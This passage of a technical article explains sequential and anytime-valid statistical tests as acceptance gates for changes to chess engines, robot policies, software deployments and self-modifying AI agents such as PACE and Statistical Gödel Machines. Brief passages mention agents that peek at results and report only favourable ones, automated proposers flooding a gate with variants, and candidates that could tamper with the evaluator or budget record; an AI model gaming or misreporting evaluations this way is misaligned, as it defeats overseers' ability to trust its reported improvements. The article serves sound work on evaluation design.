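| +1 | 9% | 99% |
| +2 | 77% | over 99% |

According to Next Chess Move, a simplification of Stockfish's multi-threaded search passed its long test in September 2025 after 374,270 games, winning 95,978 and losing 96,113. The new version scored slightly worse, but the evidence was strong enough to rule out a large loss of strength. Tolerating small losses like this lets them accumulate over many patches.

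The simplification bounds are much easier to pass, so developers have a reason to choose them for ordinary patches. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires approval before anyone uses them for bug fixes or other special cases, so that they don't become contributors' "preferred toy". It also forbids contributors to stop a standard test by hand, except to fix a critical bug very early on. Developers may try an idea about four or five times. They may combine at most two trivial patches that narrowly failed and test them together.

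The guide also recommends testing most code reorganisations that should not change how the engine plays, in case they have side effects. The speedrun exempted changes of that kind from its statistical test, and four records exceeded the loss limit.

Maintainers can overrule the tests in both directions, and a patch that passes still needs review. In February 2026, the project adopted a new neural network that had failed the short test after 189,184 games but passed the long one after 37,902 (Stockfish, 2026). Three months later, maintainers reverted a patch after finding that its two test links referred to different code changes, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* documents. Even if both tests were statistically sound, they did not provide valid evidence for the version that maintainers had merged.

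### How long tests take and how many patches pass

When the hypotheses are 2 normalised Elo apart, a sequential test takes about 160,000 games on average if one of them is exactly true, and about 260,000 if the true value is midway between them. The equivalent fixed-size test would take about 330,000. Harmful patches fail faster. With the short test's bounds, rejecting a patch that loses 2 points takes about 59,000 games.

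Actual tests vary widely around these averages. A gain test in April 2026 passed after 38,400 games, while a patch from November 2025 needed 134,144. The slowest tests tend to be of patches whose effect is near the midpoint between the bounds. In the forum thread *SPRT questions*, Blass describes an older test that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with an LLR of 0.72. Its score implied a gain of about 1.3 Elo, almost exactly halfway between the bounds when converted to ordinary Elo.

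For version 15, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Volunteers played roughly a billion games in the preceding year. If that year roughly matches the development period, they played just under 80,000 games per change tested, including games for purposes other than testing patches. The low pass rate is plausible given the quality of the patches developers submit. In *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches*, a forum discussion started by Deberger (2020), Van den Bergh estimated that the true effects of patches average about −1 Elo, with a standard deviation of 1. If the effects are normally distributed, only 16% of patches gain any Elo.

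### Accepted gains and measured progress

Stockfish 15 beat version 14 by 36 Elo, an average of 0.18 Elo for each of the 200 changes. Later gains were similar, at up to 46 Elo both for Stockfish 17 over version 16 and for Stockfish 18 over version 17.

Selection inflates the estimates for accepted patches here too, and Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the measured gain between versions is typically smaller than the sum of these estimates. It gives no figure for the difference, but the bias must be large under the LLR formula, because a long test can accept a patch only if its measured gain is above 1.5 normalised Elo, the midpoint of the test's bounds. The raw estimates for a hundred accepted patches would therefore total more than 150 normalised Elo, even if none of the patches had any true effect.

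Patches that pass quickly have the most inflated estimates, because they need a large measured gain to reach the boundary in a few games. In *Stockfish and latest +6 ELO patch!*, Jouni points to a patch that passed after 5,392 games with an estimate of +6.32 Elo, while a separate test of the same patch gave −5. The second estimate was also noisy, but the first does not justify expecting a gain of 6 Elo.

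To measure total progress, Fishtest regularly plays the development version against a fixed earlier release. According to the FAQ, these "regression tests" are not meant to detect regressions, because the acceptance tests are strict enough to keep almost all of them out. In January 2020, however, a regression test did detect a loss after several new patches were added, all of which had passed the acceptance tests as gains.

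The maintainers responded by testing the removal of five patches, first separately and then together. Each removal passed the simplification tests, but this was weak evidence against the individual patches, since removing a harmless one would usually pass too. In the more informative combined test, the version without the five patches won 1,079 games and lost 964, an advantage of about 5 Elo, though early stopping probably inflated that figure. The project reverted all five patches, and a new match against the fixed release was neutral. The maintainers also decided to make the bounds stricter, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848*.

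Forum participants disagreed about the cause. One blamed repeated attempts and lenient bounds in the short test. Deberger questioned the long-standing assumption that the gains of separate patches add up. The removal tests can't distinguish these explanations, because the same result could come from five patches that passed by chance or from five that interfere with one another.

Comparisons with a fixed version also have limited precision. Three successive matches against Stockfish 10 in 2019, quoted in the forum thread *Stockfish patches*, gave gains of 24.06, 22.75 and 23.69 Elo, each with a margin of error of about 2 Elo. The patches accepted between these matches could therefore have added a point or two, or nothing.

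### How far the precedent applies to AI models

Several parts of Fishtest's design can be used directly in a gate for model changes. A developer can pair evaluations, filter candidates with a test that needs little compute before running one that needs much more, set separate bounds for gains and simplifications, and compare the current version with a fixed reference. The main difficulty is getting enough observations.

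A short chess game takes about 30 seconds on one processor core and a long one about 3 minutes. Stockfish can draw on tens of thousands of cores, and 10,000 of them working on a single test would finish 100,000 long games in half an hour. The engines can keep playing new games for as long as the test requires.

A benchmark, by contrast, has a fixed number of questions. The two *zip2zip++* training runs in the first section disagreed on 240 of 1,319 maths problems, and one run won 132 of them. Testing a 50% win rate against 55% on those results gives an LLR of 1.20. The test is still undecided at the end of the benchmark, which provided fewer than half of the 530 pairs the test needs on average. The evaluator can reject the candidate by default, which keeps the chance of false acceptance at no more than 5.3% but reduces the power. Asking the same questions again would reduce the noise in each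 answer but not show how the two versions compare on other problems.

Training procedures are even harder to test. In the first section, detecting a small gain with 80% power took 620 pairs of training runs. An SPRT with the same power would need about 380 pairs on average, which is still more than two and a half days of five-minute runs.

Stockfish plays new games for each test but starts them from a shared collection of openings, so patches that happen to suit those openings are more likely to pass. According to the FAQ, the measured gains of these patches may shrink when the engines play from a different collection. A model benchmark that reuses the same questions for every test leaves far more room for this kind of selection.

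Stockfish also has an unusually good measure of success. A patch that makes the engine play worse will lose games, so the test for gains also detects harm to playing strength. But maintainers sometimes care about more than playing strength. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* shows that in November 2025 they accepted a patch despite its failing the long test, because it found forced checkmates in 3,437 of 6,554 test positions, 100 more than the existing version. They needed a separate measurement to see that benefit, and they had to decide whether the benefit outweighed the failed test.

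A language model has many more such properties, including those that matter for safety. Running more maths problems would make the evaluator more certain of a capability gain but provide no evidence about those properties.

Stockfish's limits on retries also depend on people following them. If a worthless idea has a 5% chance of passing a test, five independent attempts give it a 23% chance of passing at least once, and a hundred give it a 99% chance. An automated proposer can make a hundred small variations of one idea in a night, and a gate that treats each as a new candidate would give every variation its own 5% chance.

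## Tests that stay valid however often the results are checked

Wald's test ends when the evidence reaches one of its two boundaries. Evaluations of AI models often end before then because the benchmark runs out of questions or another job needs the processors. Someone may also want to add 500 new tasks to an inconclusive result. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its limit on false acceptances in all of these cases. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field and builds such tests from bets.

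### Betting against the null hypothesis

The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets a fraction λ of current wealth that the candidate will win the next discordant pair. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. Tasks that both versions solve, or that neither solves, leave it unchanged. The evaluator accepts the candidate when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a test at the 5% level.

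If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each discordant pair with probability at most one half, so the bet is at best fair and expected wealth never exceeds 1. A well-chosen stake makes wealth grow if the candidate is better.

Suppose the evaluator stakes half the wealth each time. Eight straight wins are enough, since seven bring the wealth to 17.1 and the eighth brings it to 25.6. One loss halves the wealth, so the candidate needs ten wins, because nine wins and a loss give only 19.2. It needs eleven wins with two losses and thirteen with three.

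The guarantee comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. *Ville's inequality* states that if the null hypothesis is true,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose an evaluator stops betting as soon as wealth reaches 20. No stopping plan can make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is at most 1. Wealth is never negative, so it can reach 20 in at most one run out of 20 without pushing the average above 1.

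The 5% limit applies to the chance of ever getting a false positive, however many times the evaluator checks, so the evaluator can check or stop at any time and for any reason. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies with no real effect and 100 checks each. Betting-based tests gave false positives in about 2% of these studies, compared with 37.6% for stopping at the first p-value below 0.05.

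Wealth is the simplest example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. Its value at one moment is an *e-value*. The evaluator can multiply e-values from separate batches, as long as they set each bet before seeing the result it applies to. If a candidate finishes one benchmark with a wealth of 4, it needs a fivefold increase on new tasks to reach 20.

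The betting test has no lower boundary, so testing a useless candidate could go on forever. The evaluator can abandon a candidate at any point and for any reason without raising the chance of a false acceptance, though doing so reduces the test's power.

### Choosing the stake

In the previous section's example, Wald's likelihood ratio was multiplied by 1.1 after each win and by 0.9 after each loss. It therefore equals the wealth of an evaluator who starts with one unit and stakes a tenth of their current wealth each time. Brannath and Fischer (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that such a likelihood-ratio bet is Wald's test without the lower boundary.

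If the candidate wins a share p of discordant pairs, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

g = p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ)

per pair, and the test needs about ln(1/α)/g pairs to accept. The best stake for fast growth is 2p − 1, a result that goes back to John Kelly's work on gambling in the 1950s. A stake of 0.1 therefore suits a candidate that wins 55% of discordant pairs, and a stake of 0.5 suits one that wins 75%. The table gives the approximate average number of discordant pairs to acceptance at the 5% level.

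| Stake | Straight wins needed | Candidate wins 55% | Candidate wins 60% | Candidate wins 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 600 | 200 | 66 |
| 0.2 | 17 | no steady growth | 150 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 8 | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | 23 |

A stake that is too small requires more tasks than necessary, but one that is too large can make the test almost useless. With half the wealth at stake, a win does not make up for a loss, and wealth grows only if the candidate wins more than 63% of discordant pairs. A candidate that wins 55% of them, which meant a real gain of 1 percentage point in the earlier examples, has at most a 16% chance of ever passing, even with unlimited tasks. The two *zip2zip++* training runs split their discordant problems 132 to 108, which gives a wealth of 3.3 with a stake of 0.1 but only about half a billionth with a stake of 0.5. If all the wealth is at stake, a single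 loss reduces it to zero and no later evidence can restore it.

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) measured how the stake affects power in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*. They simulated trials of a treatment that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, with up to 200 patients in each group and a significance level of 2.5%. With the best stake, 0.31, the test detected the benefit in 72% of trials. Power fell to 59% with a stake of 0.5 and to 12% with a stake of 0.1. The false positive rate stayed below 2.5% throughout, so a poorly chosen stake reduces power but does not invalidate the guarantee on false positives.

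An evaluator who doesn't know how large the gain will be can divide the starting wealth among several stakes and add up the results. The total is still a valid e-process, because an average of fair bets is fair. If one third goes to each stake in the table, the total reaches 20 at the latest when the most successful account has multiplied its money by 60 instead of 20. That takes about 37% more pairs than using the best stake alone, or roughly 820 instead of 600 for the candidate that wins 55%, but the evaluator avoids the risk of choosing a stake that would almost never lead to the candidate's acceptance. Ten straight wins would be enough for acceptance, compared with eight for the stake of 0.5 alone.

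The evaluator has to fix the shares before seeing any results. The evaluator can also spread the wealth over every stake at once, an approach related to Thomas Cover's "universal portfolio" from investment theory. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (Ryu and Bhatt, 2022) gives a close approximation that takes constant computing time per observation. Or the evaluator can estimate the best stake from the results so far and update it before each new task.

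### Confidence sequences

An evaluator usually wants to know how large a gain is as well as whether there is one. Repeated checking makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval unreliable too. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator constructs it by betting separately against every possible value and keeping each value until the wealth from betting against it reaches 20.

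For the 132 wins in 240 discordant problems, an ordinary confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 49% to 61%. A confidence sequence built from bets spread evenly over all win rates runs from 44% to 65%, which is about 1.7 times as wide. The wider interval stays valid even if the results are checked after every problem and more problems are added later.

An evaluator can also use a confidence sequence to drop a candidate once the upper end of the interval falls below the smallest gain worth having. Betting directly against a gain of that size can be quicker. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a treatment that raised the response rate by 3 points when doctors wanted at least 10. With up to 300 patients per group, a direct bet at the 10% level identified the treatment as not worth pursuing in 54% of trials, half of those within 108 pairs of patients. A 95% confidence sequence did so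 in 14%, though its stricter error level accounts for part of the difference.

### Group sequential designs

Long before e-processes became popular, clinical researchers handled repeated checking differently, with *group sequential designs*. They fix a maximum sample size and a limited number of checks, then set a stricter threshold at each check than a single test would need, so that the false-positive rate over the whole trial stays at α. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. Lan and DeMets generalised both with a *spending function*, which specifies how much of α the trial may have used by each stage and allows the timing of the checks to change. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) describes these rules as still the default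 in clinical trials and at large technology companies.

In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation with 20 checks, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold fell from 9.6 standard errors at the first check to 3.0 at the halfway point and 2.1 at the end. A single ordinary test uses 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming design detected the 15-point benefit in 86% of trials, and the e-process detected it in 72%. With five checks, the detection rates were 87% and 69%.

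The gap in power was wider for the smaller of two simulated benefits. With five checks and a 20-point benefit, the group sequential design had 98% power and the e-process 90%. With a 10-point benefit, power was 55% and 26%. Sokolova and Sokolov also simulated a trial modelled on the British test of dexamethasone for COVID-19, in which deaths fell by 2.8 percentage points. With 2,000 patients in each group, the e-process detected the benefit in only 31% of simulations. Most proposed changes to AI models have effects smaller than this, so the loss of power is a serious drawback for a gate.

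A group sequential design is more powerful than an open-ended test because the end of the data is known in advance, so the design can use its whole error allowance by then. An open-ended test has to reserve some for results that may never arrive. Brannath and Fischer prove that either method can be rewritten as the other, and their proof suggests a way to use a known endpoint in an open-ended test. Suppose wealth stands at 8 and the evaluator knows that only 200 tasks remain. The evaluator can run one ordinary test on those 200 tasks at a level of 8/20, or 40%. Passing multiplies wealth by 2.5, to 20, while failing reduces it to zero. The bet is fair because a useless candidate passes at most 40% of the time. A failure leaves no wealth to continue with, so the bet makes sense only when there will be no more tasks.

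Holmes and Walker (2026) use a related idea in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*. After each observation, their procedure calculates the probability that a fixed-sample test will reject the null hypothesis at its planned end, assuming the remaining data follow that hypothesis. It stops once this probability is high enough. They report power close to the best possible.

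A group sequential design is usually the better choice for a gate when the benchmark has a fixed number of problems, such as 1,319. An e-process is more useful when the number of tasks isn't fixed, the checks are irregular, or the evaluator wants to carry evidence over from one benchmark to the next.

### PACE, a betting gate for self-modifying agents

In June 2026 the independent researcher ZayxShawn published *PACE*, which applies the betting test to agents that rewrite their own prompts. For each candidate prompt, its acceptance gate resets wealth to 1 and runs the old and new prompts on the same development tasks. The gate skips tasks where the two prompts tie and bets half the wealth on each of the others. If wealth reaches 20, the new prompt replaces the old one immediately. If the tasks run out first, the gate rejects the new prompt.

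If a candidate is no better, Ville's inequality limits the chance of accepting it to 5%. This guarantee applies to each candidate separately, and ZayxShawn says explicitly that it doesn't cover the whole run. Whether a long run also needs a correction for the number of candidates is disputed. The guarantee also assumes that each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, given the earlier pairs. Repeatedly using the same tasks to guide the search could undermine that assumption.

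The experiments used three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A separate language model proposed one prompt edit per round. The development set had only 40 tasks. ZayxShawn audited accepted edits on another 120 tasks that the gate never used, and counted an accepted edit as false if accuracy on those tasks stayed the same or fell.

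In the first experiment, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that deleting it would produce a large gain, and repeated the run with five random seeds. The second experiment used three seeds and had no large gain to find. The agent's wording was partly random, which made its development scores fluctuate.

| Experiment | Model | Greedy: edits kept per run | Greedy: share false | PACE: edits kept per run | Accuracy change, greedy | Accuracy change, PACE |
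|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| Planted gain | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 points | +74 points |
| No gain | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 points | 0 |
| No gain | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 points | −1 point |
| No gain | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the planted-gain experiment, PACE kept only the real improvement in every run. The greedy rule also kept it, along with edits that did nothing or did harm. On the 3B model, the standard deviation of the accuracy gain across seeds was 30 points for the greedy rule and 4 for PACE, so the 20-point difference in their averages is not reliable. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule on the 1.5B model because it could stop partway through the development set. A paired test that always ran the full set was just as accurate. The experiment therefore supports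 using a statistical test, but provides little evidence on whether that test needs to be anytime-valid.

The false-acceptance rates for PACE are based on very few edits. Its 0% in the planted experiment comes from five accepted edits per model. In the second experiment, the paper reports a rate of 33% for PACE on both the 0.5B and 1.5B models, but PACE accepted only 0.3 edits per run over three runs, which is one edit per model. The 33% only makes sense as an average over runs that counts the two runs with no accepted edits as zero, so the single edit accepted on each model was false. This is consistent with the guarantee. The greedy rule accepted 62 edits across its three runs on the 0.5B model, so there were at least 62 candidates, and a 5% gate could wrongly accept about three out of 62 useless ones. The fixed-size paired test's reported rate of 67% on the 1.5B model is also based on very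 few edits, in this case two.

The greedy rule's rates have much larger denominators, but the audit uses a small sample. A true gain of 1 point would add about one correct answer in 120, so the audit would often label such an edit false. Some of the edits that ZayxShawn counts against the greedy rule may therefore have been small improvements. The finding that the rule kept 13 to 21 edits per run without raising accuracy is more reliable. It also held on other tasks, where the rule kept 12 edits per run on SVAMP, a second set of maths problems, and 14 to 16 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

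PACE's settings explain why it accepted so few edits. It accepts an edit only if at least eight of the 40 tasks are discordant, so it would reject one that fixed seven tasks and broke none, a gain of 17.5 points on the development set. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault that lowered the 1.5B model's score by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points on average. The greedy rule recovered all 18, but 17% of the edits it kept were harmful.

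ZayxShawn warns against using PACE when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad edit. The paper suggests a higher α or a larger development set in that case, but neither helps much when half the wealth is staked. For a candidate that wins 55% of discordant pairs, raising α to 10% increases the maximum chance of acceptance from 16% to 24%, and adding tasks cannot raise it further. A developer looking for small gains would also need to lower the stake, or use a mixture.

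### STEP and the comparison of robot policies

Robotics researchers often have even fewer trials to work with, because a person may have to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing two *policies*, the programs that control a robot's actions. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials in advance, such as 500. An optimisation program then works out whether to stop or continue for every possible count of successes at each stage, while spreading the error allowance evenly over the trials.

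STEP fixes the maximum number of trials in advance, so it is not an e-process, but this gives it an advantage similar to that of group sequential designs. Snyder and colleagues compared it with an e-process and an older sequential test. All three methods were quick when the difference was large. In a towel-folding task, one version of a policy succeeded in 56% of trials and a later version in 92%. Every method detected the improvement within 23 trials of each version, though the team had run 50 of each. When the difference was 10 percentage points, the e-process was less likely than STEP to reach a decision, especially when success rates were near 50%. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing methods.

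One robot model put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials and another did so in 76 of 100, but the difference was not significant under any method tested. Snyder and colleagues estimated that confirming a true difference of this size would require allowing up to about 500 trials, roughly ten times the usual number in the field.

Recording partial success can provide more information from each trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to graded scores for task progress and reports needing up to 50% fewer trials than sequential tests that use only success or failure. The same could work for AI agents if a benchmark gives credit for completed steps and those steps reflect what the developer cares about.

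### Canary tests at Netflix

Software companies use sequential tests to catch bad updates before they reach everyone. In a *canary test*, the company gives the new version to a small random group of users, keeps a similar group on the old one and compares them. Netflix's earlier system used fixed-size tests, but developers kept rerunning them during experiments to find faults sooner, which led to false alarms. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe the system that replaced it in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*.

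The new method places confidence sequences around the whole distribution of a measurement, since an update can leave the average unchanged while making the worst cases worse. One test of the delay between pressing play and the start of a video detected an increase after about 65 seconds, at the 1% significance level. In another test, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the system detected the drop in successful starts in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old approach would have taken 30 minutes or more.

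The null hypothesis in the first test was that the new version is no worse, and in the second that the two versions do not differ. The 1% level therefore limits the chance of a false alarm, but not the chance of missing a fault. To pass an update with confidence, the system has a second stopping rule, which waits until the confidence sequence rules out any difference larger than a tolerance the developer has chosen. This takes far more data. By the paper's formula, ruling out a shift of more than 5 percentage points anywhere in the distribution could require about 58,000 observations from each version. Netflix can collect that many quickly, but few AI safety evaluations could.

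In a 2026 article for *ERCIM News*, Lindon argues that canary tests are the right gate for code written by AI, which developers now release faster and with less supervision. An agent could also use them to find faults by reading the changes in a failed update, guessing which line was responsible, editing it and running a new canary. Lindon prefers anytime-valid tests to group sequential ones because the data arrive continuously and every minute of delay exposes more users to a fault. A canary may also track hundreds of related measurements at once, and e-values make it easier to limit false discoveries among them.

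Lindon goes too far in calling formal statistical guarantees "the only protection available" against agents that peek at results and report only the favourable ones, since a company can also restrict what an agent may edit or have someone else run the tests. The case for canaries is convincing where faults show up quickly in data the company already collects, as a failed video does. But an AI-written change that leaks private data under unusual conditions could pass all of these measurements, and the canary group exposed to it would be real users.

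## Controlling errors across thousands of decisions

The betting gate in the previous section limits the chance of error for each candidate separately. An automated loop may test thousands of candidates, so small chances of error add up. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 candidates at the 5% level with 80% power, and 5% of them are truly better than the incumbent. The gate accepts 400 of the 500 real improvements, but it also accepts 475 of the other 9,500 candidates. More than half of the changes it keeps are false acceptances, even though every test worked as designed.

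### Three error rates

The guarantee an operator gets depends on which error the gate limits. Let R be the number of candidates the gate accepts over a whole run, and V the number of false acceptances among them.

*Per-decision control* limits each candidate's chance of false acceptance to α. The expected value of V is then at most α times the number of useless candidates. The operator knows how fast errors can build up, but the total has no limit.

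The *familywise error rate* is the probability that V, the number of false acceptances, is at least 1. If a gate holds it to 5%, the operator can be 95% confident that every accepted change in the run was a real improvement, however many candidates the gate tested.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of V / max(R, 1), where V is the number of false acceptances and R is the total number of acceptances. This share is zero in a run with no acceptances. Limiting the rate to 5% allows a gate more false acceptances as it finds more real improvements. Because the limit applies to the average over possible runs, a gate could meet it by making no false acceptances in 19 runs out of 20 and only false acceptances in the other. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) therefore recommends also limiting the probability of a high false share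 when that share can differ greatly from its average.

If no candidate is a real improvement, any acceptance means that 100% of acceptances are false, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. The two rates differ only when some candidates are real improvements.

The table compares how many tasks each of the three kinds of control requires for the 10,000 candidates above. The numbers come from the first section's formula for detecting a true gain of 1 point with 80% power when 10% of tasks are discordant.

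| What the gate limits to 5% | Level of each test | Expected false acceptances | Paired tasks per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error per decision | 5% | 475 | 6,200 |
| False discovery rate | 0.22% | 21 | 13,600 |
| Familywise error rate | 0.0005% | 0.05 | 27,700 |

The 0.22% level is right only if 5% of candidates are good. If 1% were good, about 22% of acceptances at that level would be false. Developers rarely know this proportion in advance.

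### Budgets that have to last

The usual way to limit the familywise error rate is to divide the allowed rate among the tests. *Online multiple testing with super-uniformity reward* (2021) describes multiplying the allowed rate by a different weight for each test, with weights that add up to 1. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate error probabilities, so it stays within the allowed rate.

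A developer who plans exactly 1,000 tests can give each one a thousandth of the budget. An open-ended search needs levels that keep shrinking, so that their sum stays finite. One such schedule runs test k at

δ / [k(k + 1)],

where δ is the whole budget. For a δ of 5%, the first three levels are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. After k tests the gate has spent δ × k/(k + 1), which never quite reaches δ. The 1,000th test runs at about 5 in 100 million, a thousandth of the level it would have had if the developer had planned for 1,000 tests.

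Wu and colleagues give a formula for how much data a test needs at a given level. If the true gain is μ and each paired difference lies between −1 and 1, a sample is large enough when

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where β is the chance of missing the gain. For a power of 80%, the squared bracket is 9.0 at the 5% level and 28.8 at the level of the 1,000th test. The stricter level therefore needs about 3.2 times as much data. Halving the gain quadruples the requirement at any level.

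This understates the relative increase in sample size that the budget requires. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers any bounded data and requires a large sample even at 5%. For a 1-point gain, it requires about 180,000 tasks, compared with 6,200 for the paired test in the first section. With that paired test, the 1,000th decision needs about 38,000 tasks, six times as many as a single test at 5%. The number grows slowly after that, and the millionth decision needs less than twice as many tasks as the 1,000th. But the significance levels tighten as the remaining gains get smaller, and both changes increase the number of tasks needed to test late candidates.

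### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu and colleagues build a complete acceptance procedure, the Statistical Gödel Machine, around a budget of this kind. They named it after the Gödel machine, a program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data, so their procedure uses a statistical test instead.

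Its main theorem shows that the probability of ever making a false acceptance is at most δ if three conditions hold. Test k must have at most an αₖ probability of accepting a useless candidate, whatever happened earlier in the run. The gate must set αₖ before seeing any of that test's results, and the levels must add up to at most δ. The proof adds up the separate probabilities and doesn't require the tests to be independent. If every test also measures the same quantity, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the incumbent's true score never falls.

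To meet these conditions, the developer has to freeze the candidate before drawing the tasks used to evaluate it. Failed and interrupted tests still use up their share of the error budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. Candidates must also have no way to alter the evaluator or the record of how much budget has been used.

Wu and colleagues first tried the procedure on a numerical integration routine, where each proposal changed how finely the routine divided an interval. They could compute every true score, so they knew which acceptances were false. Across 2,000 simulated searches of 40 rounds, a rule that accepted any gain on eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of searches. The budgeted gate made none and raised the average final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at the 5%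 level, with no overall budget, also produced no false acceptances and reached the same success rate with fewer evaluations than the gate. When the accuracy requirement was stricter, even the eight-task rule made no false acceptances.

The second experiment simulated four mixtures of helpful, useless and harmful changes. With a separate 5% test for each candidate, 3–4% of searches contained a false acceptance, and the budget reduced this to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of useless changes, not harmful ones, and the gate ended with a lower score with the budget than without it in every mixture. Where the largest available gains were small, the gate accepted 0.3 real improvements per search with the budget and 1.3 without it.

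The next table shows how quickly the budget reduces power for a candidate that wins 55% of discordant pairs, with at most 512 pairs per test. The last column gives the highest power any test could achieve at the same level with the same data.

| Test | Level | Power of the betting test | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, no budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st in the sequence | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
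| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The betting test used a stake of 0.2, which is too large for such a small gain. A smaller stake would help early on, but by the 40th test no method could detect the gain reliably without more data.

Wu and colleagues also tested the gate on a real training process, with an image classifier and ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, the proposer trained three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates and chose the one that did best on development images. The gate then compared that copy with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, a gain of 11.9 points, and the gate accepted the candidate. In the second round, the candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development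 images, but it alone was right on 401 draws and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate rejected it.

A final check on 12,804 unused images supported both decisions. The accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the model it would have replaced. Each confirmation took about 32 seconds, compared with 70 minutes to train the candidates for a round. Two decisions are too few to show whether the long-run error rate holds, and a plain 5% test would have led to the same decisions.

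The 2026 revision of the paper no longer counts several earlier results as certified improvements. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, the average gain over 25 pairs of training runs was 2.35 points, but the lower confidence bound was −79.7 points.

### How a budget runs dry

A shrinking level can make acceptance impossible as well as unlikely. Suppose ZayxShawn's gate, which stakes half its wealth on each of up to 40 tasks, used the δ/[k(k + 1)] schedule with a δ of 5%. The kth candidate would then need a wealth of 20 × k(k + 1) for acceptance, instead of 20. A candidate that won all 40 tasks would reach about 11 million, which would be too little from the 744th test onwards. If only ten tasks were discordant, wealth could not exceed 58, so even the second candidate could not be accepted.

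Statisticians call this *alpha-death*. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) describes it as the biggest practical problem in using such methods to detect unusual events. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of it. If each test can collect only a limited strength of evidence and the levels have a finite sum, the gate will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, even if real improvements never run out. The proof gives no useful estimate of when acceptances will stop. A developer can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence for later tests, but restarting the budget gives up the original guarantee.

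### Earning allowance back

The gate can instead control the false discovery rate, which allows more errors as the number of real improvements grows. Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced a method for this, *alpha-investing*, in 2008. The gate starts with a small error allowance, subtracts α/(1 − α) for each failed test at level α, and adds a fixed amount for each acceptance. If that amount is 5 percentage points, one acceptance offsets about ten failed tests at the 0.5% level. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that testing can continue indefinitely without the levels falling towards zero, as long as discoveries continue.

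Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari proposed two related rules, LOND and LORD, in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015). LORD stands for "levels based on recent discovery". In LORD++, a later and more powerful version, each acceptance adds an allowance that is spread over the tests that follow it, and each test's level is the sum of the allowances it receives. LORD++ keeps the sum of all levels so far, divided by the number of acceptances, below the target rate, as *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes.

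With a target of 5% and the weights 1/[k(k + 1)], each acceptance after the first raises the level of the next test to at least 2.5%. By the tenth test after that acceptance, its contribution to the level has fallen to 0.045%. A change is therefore easiest to accept just after another has been accepted.

LOND and its successor e-LOND raise later levels according to the total number of acceptances. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, define the level of test k in e-LOND as

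αₖ = q × γₖ × (R + 1),

where q is the target rate, R is the number of acceptances so far and the weights γₖ add up to at most 1. The gate accepts when the e-value reaches 1/αₖ. With the same weights and a target of 5%, a gate that has accepted 50 changes needs an e-value of about 390,000 at the 1,000th test. Without those acceptances it would need 20 million. LORD++ could run the same test at 2.5% if the previous candidate had just passed.

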